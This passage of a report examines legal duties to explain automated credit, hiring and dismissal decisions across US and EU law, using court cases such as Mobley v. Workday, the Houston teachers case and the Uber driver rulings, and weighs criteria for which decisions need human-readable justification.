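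The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It wanted to reduce the burden on companies and said the withdrawals were not necessarily final. It also said that much of its past guidance went beyond the law, but made no specific objection to either circular. On its website, the CFPB has replaced the text of the 2023 circular with a note that it is archived, but the page for the 2022 circular still shows the full text and doesn't mention the withdrawal.

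The duty remains, because the circulars only interpreted it. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July, but the three changes listed in a law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, do not concern reasons for refusal. The commentary still requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for complex models. A lender that can't find out why its model refused someone therefore has much the same legal problem in late 2026 as it had in 2022.

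The CFPB is now less likely to pursue a lender for giving inaccurate reasons. In its 2025 notice, the bureau announced that it would cut its enforcement to what the law requires and leave more to other federal agencies and the states. Applicants can still sue, but someone who receives a plausible letter has little reason to suspect that its reasons are wrong.

One of the 2026 changes also weakens an alternative to explanations. Krishnan argued that organisations can detect discrimination by comparing results across groups, without examining how the model works, but the amended regulation no longer recognises claims based only on unequal results. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organisations, including the National Urban League, challenged the amendments in court on 29 October.

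In July 2026 the Federal Reserve's top regulator, Michelle Bowman, said banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell, *Fed's Bowman*, 2026). In November, however, the Fed warned that rent and employment records could act as proxies for unfair lending (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

### From the letter to the repaid debt

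Even from an accurate letter, Ruth would learn only where to look, and she would still need the record itself. A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may help her get it. The lender must name the company that supplied any credit report it used. Ruth can then request a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors, as Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice* explains. The debt should be on the report, and she could send the company her receipt to dispute it.

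This route doesn't work if the false entry is in the lender's own records. Suppose Ruth had repaid a credit card from the same bank, and the bank had failed to record her last payment. If debt was a principal reason for the refusal, the letter would still have to mention it, but no outside report would contain the mistake. PYMNTS describes a similar difference for rental histories, where an applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record.

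Neither statute requires the lender to reconsider after Ruth corrects the file. She may have to apply again, even though the first refusal was the lender's mistake.

Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct it. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). Ruth would see the debt even if it came from the bank's own records. But if the model had a thousand inputs, she might need the refusal letter to know which figures to check first.

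### When a score is a decision

In European law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and significantly affect someone. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the applicant's explicit consent. When a lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can give her view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and, for decisions covered by Article 22, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

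Credit agencies had a way around these rules. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept secret the weight it gave each factor. It argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The bank couldn't have explained the score either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it.

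In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". The agency then has to comply with Article 22 and explain the score. This closed the gap between the agency and the lender, but what counts as "strongly" is still open to dispute. A bank might say that its staff treat the score as one consideration among many. The experiments on human reviewers suggest that this could be the bank's written policy even if staff follow the score almost every time.

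### What a credit agency must disclose

In case C-203/22, the court explained what "meaningful information" requires. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her creditworthiness too low. She asked for information about the logic behind the assessment, and Austrian authorities and courts spent years disputing whether the agency had given her enough.

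On 27 February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to reach its result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step will do. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

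This is more than some national courts had required. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had accepted an explanation of the weights a system gave to different factors across all cases. Under the 2025 judgment, Ruth should learn how the lender used her data, and the lender might tell her that she would have passed if she had no unpaid debt.

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. The court decided that a company may not refuse access simply by invoking them, and that national law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a secret is at stake. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in each case. This prevents the company from judging its own claim to secrecy. But an applicant may have to wait for a ruling before she gets a usable answer,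 and by then she has probably borrowed elsewhere or given up.

Ruth's simplest way to correct a false record is to use the older right to a copy of her data. She could request the copy, find the false debt and have it corrected without learning anything about the model. But the GDPR doesn't require the lender to send her reasons with the refusal, so she would have to think to ask for the data herself.

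### The new Consumer Credit Directive

The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, fills part of this gap for most ordinary consumer loans. Under Article 18(8), an applicant has rights whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so she needn't show that the lender relied heavily on a score. She can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and have a person at the lender review both the assessment and the refusal. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other European law doesn't already provide one.

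The lender must tell refused applicants when it used automated processing and how to contest the result. If the refusal followed a database search, the lender must also identify the database and report what the search found. Ruth would have a good chance of discovering the debt from the notice alone, provided the record of it came from an outside database. The right to a review may matter more, because she could show her receipt to someone able to reverse the refusal. Under American law, she could correct the file but would then have to apply again.

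It is still unclear how detailed the explanation must be. Górski notes that "logic" could mean anything from a statement that the lender used AI to an account of how the model treated one applicant. The court's reading of almost the same words in the GDPR should rule out the least informative explanations. The directive also takes effect through national laws, and nobody has yet had time to test them on many refusals.

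The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Lawyers disagree about whether an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract if a person could have made it instead. The proposed text would settle this in the lender's favour, while keeping the applicant's right to contest the decision. The package would also let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Asking to see a credit file to check it for errors should not count as abuse, though a lender that doesn't want to disclose the file might argue that it does. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree to it.

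| Law | What Ruth receives without asking | What she can request | Would she find the repaid debt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American federal law | The principal reasons, or how to get them, and the name of any credit reporting company used | A free credit report | Probably, unless the entry is in the lender's own records |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Notice that the bank used AI | Correction of the data, which the bank must show her | Yes, if she checks it |
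| GDPR | No reasons with the refusal | Her data, an explanation, correction and human intervention | Yes, if she asks for her data |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Notice of automated processing and the result of any database search | An explanation and a human review | Probably, from the database result or during the review |

In most of these cases, Ruth would find the debt by seeing a record rather than by understanding the model. If changing jobs lowered an applicant's score and was a principal reason for the decision, American law would require the lender to list "time in current job". Under the European rules, she might learn how much it had mattered, and the directive would let her argue with someone about it.

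### What lenders do in practice

Many financial firms use AI they don't fully understand. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 British firms in 2024 and found that three-quarters used AI. Only 34 percent said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46 percent said they understood it partially, often because another company had built it. Most of the firms using AI used some method of explaining it, and SHAP was among the most common. The survey covered insurers and other firms as well as lenders, and many of the uses had nothing to do with credit.

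In January 2025, before its change of policy, the CFPB reported that examiners had found lenders using scoring models with more than a thousand inputs. The CFPB told some of these lenders to test whether their methods for choosing reasons were accurate. They had adopted complex models while the duty to give reasons was in force, and had apparently begun sending reasons before properly checking them.

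Other evidence suggests that banks are cautious about using complicated models. Górski cites interviews in which banks preferred simpler models that were accurate enough, and says his own experience confirms this. Bank staff found such models easier to work with, and they used explanations mainly to improve the models rather than to inform customers. The duty to give reasons may have encouraged this caution, but so may the cost of building and checking complicated models. The interviews predate the newest pretrained models, which need far less work to set up.

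These duties seem to have made opaque models harder for lenders to use without preventing their use. The 2022 circular came closest to a ban, because it prohibited any model if the lender could not accurately identify the reasons for its decisions. But lenders could respond by finding a method that produced reasons, and Wells Fargo's researchers designed theirs for this purpose. Some of the resulting letters are probably accurate, especially where the model is nearly additive and the lender groups related inputs sensibly.

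Anyone can see whether a refusal letter contains specific reasons, but only someone with access to the model can tell whether they are the right ones. A lender that gives no reasons risks a complaint from every applicant it refuses. If it gives wrong reasons, the main risk is that examiners will find out, and the CFPB has said it will do less to enforce the rules. Lenders therefore have a much stronger incentive to give reasons than to make sure they are true.

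## Hiring and dismissal by automated systems

An American lender that refuses Ruth a loan must give her its reasons or tell her how to get them, but an employer that turns her down for a job usually has no such duty and may not reply at all. She rarely learns whether a person or a program rejected her, or what information the employer had about her.

Employers also have no agreed way to measure whether a decision was right, and they never see how the people they rejected would have done. Dismissal is more serious than rejection because the employee loses an income she already has, and she may have moved house or signed a lease because of it. Even so, most private employers in the United States may dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is lawful.

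### How screening software ranks applicants

Workday supplies software that employers use to collect and screen applications. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of its features, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts the skills named in a job posting and in an applicant's documents, and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. According to Workday, its customers can turn this feature off or ignore the results.

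Another company, Eightfold AI, gives applicants a Match Score from 0 to 5, in steps of half a point. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which two applicants filed against the company in January 2026, describes the method from Eightfold's own publications:

1. A language model compares the job with the applicant's history. It can recognise, for example, that a machine learning engineer at a fintech company and a data scientist at an insurer may do similar work.
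2. The software calculates further factors, such as the overlap in skills, whether the applicant's seniority fits, and how closely she resembles people who have done the job well.
3. A model that has learned from tens of millions of past applications combines these factors into a score.

Eightfold says the score ranks candidates by "likelihood of success". But according to its marketing material, the model learns from outcomes that include who got interviews, offers and jobs. To that extent, the score predicts what earlier recruiters decided, not how well anyone worked, so it could be very accurate and still repeat those recruiters' mistakes.

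A ranking is also harder to explain than a refusal of credit, because the result depends on the other applicants. Suppose a recruiter has time to read 40 of 400 job applications. If 30 applicants score 5 and another 45 score 4.5, the recruiter will read only 10 of the 45. Even a full explanation of how the software calculated the 4.5 would not tell one of the other 35 why nobody read her application. The same application might have got her an interview a week earlier, when the other applicants were weaker. To explain the rejection fully, the employer would have to tell her about other people's applications, which it normally has to keep confidential.

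### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that use Workday's software and been rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its software discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegate part of the work of rejecting applicants to the software.

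On 16 May 2025 she allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over, so that they could join his claim of age discrimination. He had to meet only a lenient standard at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). To win, the applicants will have to show that older people did significantly worse, identify a practice, and prove that it caused the difference.

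None of this requires explaining any individual rejection, so the case is a practical test of Krishnan's suggestion that comparing results across groups is enough to detect discrimination. So far, it has shown that outsiders need a lot of information to make that comparison.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group and opposed a separate request for nationwide classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that for most of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored them. It adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained from the lawsuit did not include it.

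Workday also points to the applicants' own statements, which describe rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the software made no difference, since most applicants to most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, and people who got the job had no reason to join the suit.

A better test would compare interview rates by age at employers with and without the feature. Suppose employers without it interview 10 percent of younger applicants and 8 percent of older ones, while similar employers with it interview 10 percent and 5 percent. The age gap is three percentage points wider with the feature, which would suggest that the software contributed to it. This test would require knowing which applicants had been scored and how old they were. If employers had to tell applicants that software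 had scored them, there would be no dispute about who had been scored, even if nobody could explain the scores.

Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the judge also refused to exclude people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday acquired after Mobley sued. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 she let the claims under Californian law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state. The law firm Duane Morris stresses that the June decision did not settle whether the software discriminates. The next hearing is on 9 March 2027.

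### The Eightfold suit

The two applicants suing Eightfold don't have to prove discrimination. One of them, Erin Kistler, has a degree in computer science and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for jobs at PayPal through a page with "eightfold.ai/careers" in its web address, and did not get an interview. She told the New York Times, in a remark Mondaq quotes, that she couldn't address the problem because employers gave her no feedback.

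Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik argue that Eightfold's scores and profiles are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the same statute that would help Ruth get her credit file. The act gives job applicants more protection than borrowers. An employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get her permission. It must also send her a copy before rejecting her because of the report, so that she has a chance to correct it. The complaint alleges that Eightfold met none of its own duties under the act, and makes similar claims under California law.

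Eightfold denies the allegations and says that its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide. This may not fully answer the allegations, because in 2024 the CFPB advised that a company could be covered if it scored applicants using data from anyone other than the employer receiving the score, including the company's other customers. But the bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025, as Built In reports, so the court will have to interpret the statute without it. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the matter, and that applying decades-old reporting laws would stretch developers' responsibility too far.

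The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) provides for damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so damages for a million affected applicants could total $100 million to $1 billion. By April 2026 the class action had moved from a county court to the federal court for Northern California, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

If the applicants win, they will gain the right to see and dispute what Eightfold reports about them, the same kind of access that would let Ruth find her repaid debt. This would help them correct factual errors, such as a missing degree or a job that belonged to someone else with the same name, but it would help less with Eightfold's inferences. Akin Gump notes that, according to the complaint, the software labels applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert". An applicant has no document that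 would disprove "introvert" the way a receipt would disprove Ruth's debt. To challenge the label, the applicant would need to know what the software inferred it from and why introversion should count against her.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, has chosen automated recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027. Participating authorities investigate the subject in their own countries and then compare their findings. They don't have to wait for an applicant to sue, and they can demand records from employers and software suppliers that a rejected applicant would struggle to obtain.

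### The Houston teachers

In 2017 a federal court in Texas considered what a public employer must let teachers check before dismissing them over a secret score. The Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. The system compared the progress of each teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the average across Texas. It then divided the difference by a measure of its uncertainty and sorted teachers by the result into five bands, from "well above" to "well below" average.

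Suppose a teacher's pupils fell 1.5 points short of the average gain, with a standard error of 0.8. Her index would be about −1.9, just inside the "below" band, which ended at −2. If a clerical error put the shortfall at 2 points, her index would be −2.5 and she would be rated "well below". In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of teachers whose pupils' growth it rated ineffective, so a teacher could lose her job because of such an error.

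SAS treated its software as a trade secret. The district did not check the scores itself or pay anyone else to check them. It conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information they had. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

The district also admitted that mistakes could happen and that it would not promptly correct them. It had told teachers that changing one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score. Judge Stephen Smith was troubled that the district put cost before accuracy, and more troubled that one teacher's wrong score could alter everyone else's. A teacher would need the data behind every score in the district to confirm that her own was right.

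Several teachers and their union sued under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids states from taking a person's property without due process. The teachers' contracts gave them a property interest in their jobs. An earlier appeals court ruling required a school to tell a teacher why it was dismissing her in enough detail for her to show any error. Judge Smith concluded that Houston's teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct and so could lose their jobs by mistake.

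SAS did not have to publish its code. The judge reasoned that if a public body's use of a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy while keeping the algorithm secret. He also rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise tools for legitimate ends. He allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial, but the parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of value-added scores that the teachers could not verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

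This standard is stricter than the American duty to give reasons for refusing credit. A letter giving "low student growth" as the reason would have been specific and true to the score, but it would not have helped a teacher find the clerical error. Publishing the formula would not have been enough, because she would still have lacked the other teachers' data. The judge wanted teachers to be able to check that the district had calculated their scores properly under its own method, though he did not ask for an explanation of why the model should predict good teaching.

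The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the constitutional argument works only against public employers, so teachers dismissed by a private company over the same scores couldn't have used that argument.

### Uber, Ola and symbolic review

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have been able to rely on European data protection law. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers from Britain and Portugal, who had sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European base. Some had lost access to Uber's app after the company's software flagged signs of fraud. Uber argued that Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions made by software alone, didn't apply because members of a risk team had reviewed the cases.

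The court found that this review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown that the staff in Kraków had the knowledge and qualifications to make a real difference to the result, and the drivers had no hearing before Uber dismissed them. The court therefore treated the dismissals as automated. It ordered Uber to tell the drivers the main criteria behind the decisions and the role those criteria played, so that the drivers could understand the decisions and check whether they were correct and lawful.

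Uber objected that the information would reveal trade secrets and help people cheat. The court thought withholding everything for this reason was disproportionate, given what the drivers had lost. In October 2023 a lower court in Amsterdam found that Uber had still not complied in two drivers' cases, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

Ola's software assigned each driver a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, and used both to allocate trips. The Court of Appeal held that the company had to tell drivers how these worked. A driver with a high fraud score may get worse trips and might never discover that the company had made a decision about him.

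The Uber ruling requires the employer to prove that its human review is more than a formality. A company's records would be better evidence of this than its written policies. If audits find that 5 percent of fraud flags are mistaken, competent reviewers should reverse about 50 in every 1,000 flags. If they reverse only two, they are upholding most of the mistaken ones. But a low reversal rate suggests poor review only if the company has a separate estimate of how many flags are wrong. A high rate doesn't prove that the review is good either, since Dell'Acqua's recruiters often overruled their algorithm when it was right.

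### Recent dismissals

The clearest evidence from 2025 and 2026 that software plays a decisive part in ending people's work still comes from platforms. Human Rights Watch reported in May 2025 that 40 of the 127 platform workers it surveyed in Texas had lost access to an account, and that nearly half of these were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey was small, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. The results also don't show how often a person reviewed the case before the worker lost access. But if close to half of such decisions are mistaken, platforms are checking cases after workers lose income instead of before.

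Ordinary employers can more easily say that a manager made the decision, and few have to disclose what software the manager used. One case became public only because a bonus payment of up to $250 million was at stake. In July 2025 the South Korean games company Krafton, which faced the payment, dismissed the three leaders of Unknown Worlds, an American studio it owned. In March 2026 a Delaware judge found that Krafton's chief executive had asked ChatGPT how to avoid the payment, and that the company had followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations. She found that Krafton had no valid cause for the dismissals and ordered it to reinstate the studio's chief executive.

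A rule against fully automated dismissal would not have prevented these dismissals, because ChatGPT gave advice and a person decided. The company had also given reasons, but they failed because the dismissed men could afford to challenge them in court, where the judge could compare them with internal messages. A warehouse worker dismissed for a false reason needs such records just as much but is far less likely to get them.

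### Which laws require reasons, a human decision or notice

The European Union's AI Act classes software for recruitment, promotion and dismissal as high-risk. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the employer to explain the role such a system played in it and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 covers more cases than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies when a manager makes the decision on the basis of the software's output, but it doesn't require that a person make the decision.

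Employers would not satisfy Article 86 just by running an explanation method. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten common methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. LIME and a popular program for finding counterfactuals both got 1 for stability, so a small, irrelevant change to an application could change the explanation. SHAP got 4. The ratings are the three researchers' judgement, revised from ChatGPT's first estimates, and are meaningful only for comparing the methods.

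The EU has postponed the act's duties for high-risk employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, so a rejected applicant could argue that she already has a right to an explanation. An employer would reply that the article covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules defining those systems are in the postponed chapter.

The Platform Work Directive goes further, but only for people who work through digital platforms, whether they are employees or self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and if the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise reply within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not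 punish them for doing so. These provisions address most of what the Amsterdam court found wrong with Uber's review.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. If a country missed that deadline, a driver there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on the GDPR.

American rules vary by state, and most deal with discrimination or notice. California's civil rights regulations, which have applied to automated hiring since October 2025, require employers to keep records for four years. The law firm Holland & Hart notes that software suppliers may count as the employer's agents under these regulations. They don't entitle rejected applicants to reasons, but the state's privacy regulations come closer. From January 2027, larger businesses that let software replace human judgement in hiring or dismissal must tell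 people beforehand and, on request, explain the software's logic and how they used its output. An employer can avoid these duties by having a person make a genuine decision, so it again matters what counts as genuine.

California's legislature has also passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would stop employers from relying solely on software to dismiss or discipline people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025 and had until 30 September 2026 to decide on the new one, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Colorado has replaced its original AI law with one that imposes narrower notice and disclosure duties from January 2027. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required some employers to disclose whether AI contributed to mass layoffs. This informs the public about why jobs are disappearing, but it doesn't tell an employee why the company chose to lay her off. *AI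 Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the same Connecticut legislation prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Explanation | Human decision | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | High-risk duties start December 2027 | Yes, on request | No | Yes, under other articles |
| Platform Work Directive | National laws due 2 December 2026 | Yes, in writing | Yes, to suspend or dismiss | Yes |
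| California privacy regulations | Duties start January 2027 | Yes, on request | No | Yes |
| California civil rights regulations | In force | No | No | No |
| Colorado | Starts January 2027 | Partly, through the data used | No | Yes |
| Connecticut layoff rule | In force | No | No | Only that AI contributed |
| Illinois | In force since January 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| New York City | In force since 2023 | No | No | Yes, with a yearly bias audit |

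The federal government wants to override state rules on AI, but Epstein Becker Green describes that effort as slow and politically difficult.

A notice requirement may achieve little if nobody enforces it, as New York City's law shows. Employers that use software to screen candidates must tell the candidates in advance and publish the results of an independent bias audit, or face penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. But employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered, and a candidate who gets no notice cannot tell that she should have had one. When the city's enforcement agency checked 32 companies, it found one that appeared to be breaking the law. A state comptroller's audit of the same companies, published in December 2025, found at least 17 possible violations.

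## Criteria for deciding which decisions need a human-readable justification

A duty to explain decisions needs a clearer boundary than New York City's hiring law has, but nobody wants it to cover every automated decision. Proposals differ on which criterion should set the boundary: the stakes, the type of decision, who controls the software's rules, whether people can challenge the result, the software's role, or the mistakes it makes.

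### How much is at stake

In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed one of the best-known tests, which requires a system that could substantially affect someone's life to be able to explain its decisions. According to the 2020 briefing *Interpretable machine learning*, the committee also wanted AI systems to be "intelligible to developers, users and regulators". It accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks.

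The argument for this test is that serious mistakes justify more effort to find them. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights gives examples. In one, an older client with disabilities lost state-funded home care. The client's lawyer couldn't find out why until a witness said in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm. In another, a benefits system turned people down because of data entry errors and other flaws, which were discovered only after someone demanded and received an explanation.

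In its blueprint, the White House wanted the amount of explanation to match the risk, and said that "only fully transparent models should be used" where the consequences were high. That is stricter than the Lords' test, which a lender might claim to meet by running SHAP on an opaque model. The blueprint was only guidance, and is now kept in an archive of the Biden administration's website.

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments fill in a questionnaire that places a system on one of four impact levels. The lowest is for brief and easily reversed effects, and the highest is for severe and permanent ones. At the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision. Using several levels avoids a single cut-off, but the departments assess their own systems, and the person making the final decision may simply follow the software.

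The main weakness of a test based on stakes is that high stakes don't show whether an explanation would help. Lives can depend on software that recognises cardiac arrests during emergency calls, but people might die if the emergency services waited to use it until its decisions could be explained. The stakes also depend on whether decisions are assessed individually or together. A single rejected CV usually matters little, but rejection by the same software at 100 employers can keep someone out of work.

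A test limited to fully automated decisions would also miss many important ones. In a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2020), a member of the House of Lords said that few highly significant decisions are fully automated. Software more often supports a person's decision, for example in detecting child abuse, and the speaker wanted the law to cover those uses too.

### Whether the decision itself needs reasons

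*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that the requirement for explanation should apply to particular decisions rather than to AI in general. Robbins would expect his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing, and it would be odd to demand that children in general be explainable. Similarly, some decisions need reasons because they can harm people, whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

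Refusing a loan is one of the decisions that need a human-readable justification. Robbins would rule out opaque models for all such decisions: "Any decision requiring an explanation should not be made by machine learning". An organisation could still automate them with rules written by people.

He supports this with what he calls a catch-22:

1. An explanation is useful only if someone can tell whether the reasons in it are acceptable.
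2. To tell that, she must already know which considerations should count.
3. If she knows which considerations should count, a programmer can write them into ordinary software.
4. The organisation then has no need for machine learning.

The third step is too quick. A lender may know that debt and income are acceptable considerations without knowing how many points each should get. It can learn the points from past loans and still have a scorecard that anyone can read. The catch-22 is therefore a better argument against opaque models than against machine learning in general.

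Robbins accepts opaque models where nobody needs reasons for the decision. If a bank's software locks a card after a suspicious payment, the customer can confirm the payment and have the card unlocked. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor takes a biopsy. He reports that software for recognising cardiac arrests on emergency calls was 93 percent accurate, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster.

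In the first two examples, someone soon checks the output. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) bases its later argument on this point. A biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous, but no test shows who is the best candidate for a job. Hiring committees reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good, and even if the person they choose does well, someone they rejected might have done better.

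He thinks that when nobody can check the result, people have to judge the considerations behind it, and that post-hoc explanations don't reliably reveal them. SHAP might show that a model used race, but the model is more likely to use a combination of other inputs that stands in for race, and people may not recognise it. He concludes that organisations should avoid opaque models wherever they need interpretability. In *What machines shouldn't do*, he argues that machines should not make evaluations at all, partly because machines lack moral agency and partly because they could change our values.

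Later checks often catch only one kind of mistake. Suppose a program examines 1,000 moles, of which 50 are cancerous, and flags 100, including 45 of the cancers. Biopsies will reveal the 55 false alarms, but nobody will biopsy the five cancers the program missed. Similarly, lenders don't learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. Robbins also mentions a mole classifier that performed poorly on dark skin, which he considers a problem of accuracy rather than explanation. That seems right, but it means a hospital would need accuracy figures for each group before it could do without explanations.

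Robbins thinks the explanation should go mainly to the person using the system, because an applicant can't tell whether her debt-to-income ratio is too high. But Ruth, unlike her lender, knew that she had repaid the debt.

### Who controls the rules

In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let public authorities make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. It upheld the law on certain conditions. An authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm handled their case. The Council concluded that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

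This protects people from changes that no official chose. If software revised its rules overnight, two people with identical files could get different decisions on consecutive days, and nobody in the department could explain why.

But a model can be opaque without revising itself. The ban would not cover a neural network that stays fixed after training, although the authority might be unable to give the detailed explanation the Council also requires. A scorecard that recalculated its points every night would be easy to read but would still violate the ban if nobody approved the changes.

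Control doesn't make a rule correct either. Australian officials had complete control over Robodebt's averaging rule and kept using it for years. An authority can also lose control without using a self-revising algorithm. If it relies on a commercial language model, its decisions may change when the supplier replaces the model with a new version.

The ruling applies only to public administration, but a private employer could follow the same principle. It could approve each version of its software before using it, and keep the old versions to rerun a disputed decision.

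### Whether anyone can challenge the result

Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that it could be expensive to give people everything they need to challenge a decision. A lender would have to train several models, make sure each was fair, and have staff read whatever applicants sent in. Letting applicants query the model might also expose the company's secrets.

They argue that a right to contest a decision may mean nothing without this support. If an organisation can't provide enough of it, "it may be questionable whether the decision should be automated at all".

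This test permits opaque models in more cases than Robbins's does, because Ruth's lender could correct its mistake without explaining its model. But a lender would not pass just by sending a post-hoc explanation with every refusal, given the theorems about such explanations.

The test is a tentative suggestion and doesn't specify how much support is enough. The paper also assumes that both sides want the same thing, as when a lender wants to approve everyone who is likely to repay. Freiesleben and colleagues note that many disputes aren't like this. For example, an employer looking for an excuse to dismiss someone doesn't want to discover that its software was wrong. The paper leaves open who should provide the evidence or mediate in such cases.

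### What the software contributes

Buijsman is concerned with whether people can explain the final decision, even if they can't explain the software that helped them make it. He therefore looks at how closely the software's output resembles that decision. If a model recommends refusal and an employee only has to agree or disagree, the output is almost the same as the decision, and he would avoid using an opaque model this way.

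One reason is that people are bad at using such recommendations. He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own and 53.9 percent with advice from software that was right 86 percent of the time. When they disagreed with the software, they kept their own answer 72 percent of the time.

Buijsman gives three examples of better roles for opaque software. In the first, the software helps doctors diagnose sepsis by suggesting possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than by predicting whether a patient has it. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the software.

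His second example is a breast-screening study in Sweden. Two radiologists usually examine each scan, but in the study one radiologist and an AI system examined it independently. If either examination suggested cancer, the patient went for further tests. This method reduced the radiologists' work and detected more cancers. The radiologist didn't see the AI's result first, so it didn't influence her judgement.

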